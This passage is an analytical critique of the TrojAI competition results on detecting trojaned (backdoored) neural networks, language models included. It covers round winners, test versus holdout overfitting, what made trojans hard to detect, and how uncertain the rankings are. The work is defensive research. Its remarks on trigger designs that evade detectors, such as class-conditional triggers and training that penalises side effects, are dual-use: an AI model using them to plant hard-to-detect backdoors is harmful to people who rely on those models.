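| rl-safetygymnasium-oct2024 | Reinforcement learning | IUB | 1.00 | Not stated |
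| llm-instruct-oct2024 | Language models | All teams | Below 0.60 | None worked |

Trigger inversion led in seven of the first nine rounds, tied with weight classification in round 10 and won round 13. Classifiers trained on weights or responses led the other rounds from 11 to 18 where the winning method is known. Inversion may have led early partly because it lacked competition, since most of the known leaderboard scores for weight classifiers are from round 9 or later.

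Teams didn't always use the method they were known for. Purdue is best known for trigger inversion, but the settings of its leading round 12 entry show that it computed Jacobians and trained gradient-boosted trees on them.

The two language-model rounds show that a perfect score in one round doesn't guarantee a good score in the next. Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 on llm-pretrain-apr2024, but half a year later, every detector submitted to llm-instruct-oct2024 had an AUC below 0.6 and a CE above 1.0.

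### Recounting the successes of trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" of the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger, and say it performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Their evidence is a table of 30 results from Purdue, SRI and IUB, covering 17 rounds.

Several of SRI's ten results don't belong in that count. The memorisation score samples text from a language model and doesn't search for a trigger. The results for the two lava rounds presumably come from the Jacobian detector or a later version of it, which doesn't search for a trigger either.

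| Count | Rounds | Share of 24 detection rounds |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 17 | 71% |
| Without SRI's results | 12 | 50% |
| Also without BAIT, which reconstructs the target | 11 | 46% |

The figure of 24 rounds is the test team's own count. Excluding all of SRI's results is slightly too strict, since SRI did reconstruct triggers in the early image rounds, but the count doesn't change because Purdue has results for the same rounds. It is unclear whether SRI's round 11 entry used reconstructed triggers. If it did, the total without SRI's other results would be 13, though that entry had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.99 for linear weight classification.

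All 12 of Purdue's results have an AUC of at least 0.90 and a CE below 0.3465, the threshold for beating round 1. No weight classifier with published scores performed as consistently over as many rounds.

But this is one team's record. Only one of IUB's eight results in the same table has a CE below the threshold, and IUB's AUC fell as low as 0.61. If those entries also used trigger inversion, the general idea was not enough to do well. Purdue also built different searches for images, words, object detectors and generated text. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that moving to a new domain took the teams a lot of work.

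There are few direct comparisons between Purdue's inversion and weight classifiers. Inversion beat SRI's weight histograms by 0.92 to 0.77 in round 9, tied in round 10, and beat ICSI's layer statistics by 0.93 to 0.75 in round 13. Majurski (2023) announced in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard* that the round 13 detectors had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The spare capacity and the wider variety of models may have made the trojans harder for weight classifiers to detect.

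The evidence for the claim about larger models comes mainly from object detection and from llm-pretrain-apr2024, which had 12 test models. Most of the later rounds that other methods won used small malware classifiers or game-playing agents, so they don't contradict the claim. However, every entry in llm-instruct-oct2024 failed, which limits how far the claim extends.

### Training, test and holdout scores

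Retuning can overfit a detector to the labelled training models or, through repeated submissions, to the hidden test models. To separate these effects, the test team ran the round 4 submissions on the training, test and holdout models.

Purdue's second to fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, test and holdout. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and beat the round. SRI's last submission shows the same trade-off. Neither team did much better on the test models than on the holdout models, and Reese and colleagues conclude that the entrants were not overfitting to information from the leaderboard.

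That conclusion holds for round 4 but not clearly for other rounds. Purdue's round 2 entry had a cross-entropy of 0.32 on the test models but 0.38, above the success threshold, on the holdout models, according to notes in a copy of Purdue's code posted by jiachengyu. Other parts of the final report contain similar gaps.

| Round | Lowest CE on test models | Lowest CE on holdout models |
|---|---|---|
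| 1 | 0.303 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 0.322 | 0.318 |
| 8 | 0.307 | 0.399 |
| 9 | 0.303 | 0.391 |

The gaps in rounds 8 and 9 are slightly larger than chance would usually produce if the holdout sets were about as large as the test sets. The detector that led on round 8's test models did even worse on the holdout models than the table suggests. Leaderboard feedback or harder holdout models could have caused this. Picking the best of many submissions also favours those that happened to suit the test set, even if no team tried to exploit its scores.

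### What made trojans hard to detect

The IUB team offers a theoretical answer, which Reese and colleagues include. It treats the normal task and the trojaned task as two probability distributions over inputs and labels. The closer the two distributions are, the harder the trojan is to detect. The distance d between them satisfies

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) × Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) × Pr(B)

Pr(B) is the probability of drawing an input on which the trigger would work if added. β measures how often inputs with the trigger occur in the trojaned distribution compared with the same inputs without it, and κ measures how much rarer inputs with the trigger are in ordinary data. Δ measures how much the outputs differ, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

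Suppose there are ten equally common classes, β is 0.1 and the trigger almost never occurs naturally, so the term with κ is negligible. If the trigger works on nine classes, Z is about 1.09 and d is about 0.1 × 0.9/1.09 = 0.083. If it works on only one class, Z is 1.01 and d is about 0.010. The class-conditional trojan is therefore about eight times closer to the normal task.

The theory also fits the difficulty of the 2022 NeurIPS networks. Training a network to ignore inexact triggers makes Pr(B) smaller, and penalising differences from clean networks reduces side effects on ordinary inputs, which makes β smaller.

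The test team analysed the results to find what made detection difficult. For most rounds, it fitted a decision tree for each submission with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a CE below 0.5. The tree predicted the detector's behaviour from recorded properties of the models, such as the number of classes or the learning rate. The team then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the properties behind it, to find which mattered most. The table shows how often the detectors classified models correctly.

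| Property of the model | Round | Low values | High values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 11 | 76.2% (under 15) | 86.9% |
| Number of classes | 13 | 73.0% (under 6) | 83.2% |
| Training epochs | 10 | 94.1% (under 4) | 74.5% |
| Training epochs | 9 | 83.6% (under 26) | 97.3% |
| Network layers | 12 | 89.7% (under 7) | 83.1% |
| Network layers | 17 | 87.0% (under 5) | 95.0% |
| Precision on triggered images | 10 | 74.6% (0.40 or less) | 87.5% |
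| Precision on triggered images | 13 | 91.4% (under 0.74) | 72.4% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and precision is mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors. Only the number of classes has a consistent effect in the table. Models with few classes were harder to classify, which fits the idea that an easy task leaves spare capacity to hide a trojan. The other effects reverse between rounds. The effect of the activation function also reversed, with tanh networks easier to classify in round 12 and harder in round 17. A team therefore can't safely use one round's results to predict which models will be difficult in the next.

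The figures are also less certain than they look. For round 10, Reese and colleagues report margins of error of about one percentage point, based on 10,077 classifications, but those classifications come from 70 detectors applied to the same 144 models. The 97.3% for round 9 is based on only three models. Round 4 used about 300 models to represent about 900 million possible combinations of properties.

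The trees are weak evidence too. They usually matched the detectors' behaviour with an F1 score of at least 95%, but the team did not limit their depth and calculated that score on the data it had used to build them.

The kind of trojan had larger effects. In round 10, the detectors caught 67% of models whose trigger made the object detector mislabel things, compared with about 93% of the other trojaned models. In round 9, they caught only 32% of models with a certain phrase trigger for entity recognition, compared with about 87% of the other trojaned models, although only about 17 models had this trigger. In round 11, accuracy was over 20 percentage points higher on trojaned models with colour-filter triggers than on those without. In round 3, by contrast, Ex-Ray handled filter triggers worse than polygon triggers.

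Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors are often insensitive to architecture. Round 15 is an exception, where detectors correctly classified 94% of MobileBERT models but only 74% of TinyRoBERTa models. In round 11, IUB's detectors correctly classified 95% of ResNets and 67% of MobileNets. Even where architecture made no difference, the detectors had generally been trained on labelled models of the same architectures, so the results provide little evidence of how well a detector would work on an architecture absent from its training data.

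A second analysis used Tetrad, a program that searches for possible causes in observational data. It linked adversarial training to the best detector's scores in rounds 4 and 6, but the effect seemed small and did not grow steadily with the amount of adversarial training. The decision trees showed no sensitivity to the adversarial training method in round 6. For round 4, the Tetrad analysis also showed, more clearly, that models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one.

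### Sensitivity to a detector's own settings

The test team also measured how much retuning depends on choosing good settings. It took two strong detectors, from ICSI and Purdue, and changed one training setting at a time while keeping the rest at the values their authors recommended. For each setting it retrained the detector with 128 different values and ran it on 119 models, for a total of 15,232 answers. (Reese and colleagues label this an object-detection experiment, but the detectors' scores and the names of the attacks match round 12, the PDF malware round.)

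| Setting varied | ICSI, wrong answers | Purdue, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Features considered at each split of a tree | 20.6% | – |
| Learning rate | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Number of trees | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Depth of trees | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Minimum examples needed to split | 1.4% | – |
| Minimum examples in a leaf | 1.0% | – |
| Noise added before computing Jacobians | – | 6.7% |
| Number of samples for Jacobians | – | 6.7% |

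ICSI's detector ranged from nearly perfect to wrong on a fifth of the models, depending on the setting and the range of values tried. The two Jacobian settings apparently made no difference to Purdue's detector. It gave 1,024 wrong answers with each, exactly 8 × 128, as if it had misclassified the same eight models every time.

The learning rate mattered for both. A competing team can choose it by testing on labelled models, but someone who retrains the detector on a handful of models has far fewer to test on. A well-tuned entry's leaderboard score may therefore overstate the score that user would get.

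### How certain the rankings are

The choice of metric alone could change which entry ranked first. In round 12, one team submitted a detector that output only two values, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy (CE) of the round, 0.147, but an AUC of 0.958. Another entry from the same team had the highest AUC, 0.992, but a CE of 0.244.

If half of the 120 test models were trojaned, the two-value detector's scores exactly match the result of giving 0.92 to all 60 trojaned models and to five clean ones. The CE would be [60 × 0.083 + 5 × 2.526]/120 = 0.147, and the AUC would be 1 − ½ × 5/60 = 0.958, because ties count as half. The ideal probability for a group of 65 models with 60 trojans is 60/65, or 0.923, so the team's 0.92 was nearly optimal for this test set. The team may have learned that value from the training models or from earlier leaderboard scores.

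Another team improved its round 11 CE from 0.35 to 0.26 between its 30th and 44th submissions, while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. Most of that work went into adjusting probabilities. Repeated submissions also give a team more chances to score well by luck. In round 12, ten teams made 120 submissions that passed the test team's quality threshold, which equaled the number of test models. The 2022 NeurIPS challenge's limit of five submissions gave teams far fewer such chances.

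Time limits decided which methods could compete at all, and ruled out slow searches such as Neural Cleanse from round 2.

Small test sets make close rankings unreliable. For a detector with an AUC of A, tested on m trojaned and n clean models, the usual approximation of the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(mn)}

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Round 8 is a good example because its test set was fairly large. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, it had 360 models, half of them trojaned. ICSI's two qualifying submissions averaged an AUC of 0.934, and Purdue's best entry had 0.92.

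| | ICSI | Purdue |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, A | 0.934 | 0.920 |
| Q₁ − A² | 0.0038 | 0.0055 |
| Q₂ − A² | 0.0298 | 0.0353 |
| Standard error | 0.014 | 0.015 |

The difference is 0.014. If the two errors were independent, its standard error would be √(0.014² + 0.015²), or about 0.020. Both detectors were tested on the same models, so their errors are probably correlated and the standard error is probably smaller. With a correlation of 0.7, it would be 0.011. Either way, the difference is less than two standard errors, which is too small to show which team had the better detector. The order is reversed on CE, with 0.33 for ICSI and 0.31 for Purdue.

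In Round 1, Purdue's K-Arm ranked first on the test set, which had only 100 models, but a team called IceTorch scored better on the holdout set. NIST reports a holdout CE of 0.225 ± 0.098 and an AUC of 0.97 for IceTorch, compared with 0.281 ± 0.117 and 0.92 for K-Arm. The CE intervals overlap widely, so this reversal isn't firm evidence either.

Some differences are large enough to trust. In round 13, Purdue led ICSI 0.93 to 0.75, a gap of more than four standard errors even treating the errors as independent. In round 11, linear weight classification led 0.99 to 0.96, a gap of about two standard errors.

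### Beyond the competition models

Near the end of TrojAI, the teams worked on detectors that need few or no labelled models, which are closer to what the user of a single downloaded model needs. Reese and colleagues describe one of the most successful, which trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model and then compares the L1 norms of their weights with those of the original. A trojaned original tends to differ from its students, presumably because they learn its ordinary behaviour without the trojan. Reese and colleagues also say that most teams adapted their methods to small amounts of data, but their account of these lessons includes no scores to compare with the leaderboards.

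Methods that do well in the competitions may not do as well outside them. BAIT did well on TrojAI's language models but raised many false alarms on code-generating models in a test run by the developers of a rival scanner, who had an interest in the result.

TrojAI did not evaluate speech models, advanced reasoning models, AI agents built on language models, or models with more than about seven billion parameters. Purdue tested BAIT on larger models, but with planted targets of the kind BAIT was designed to find.
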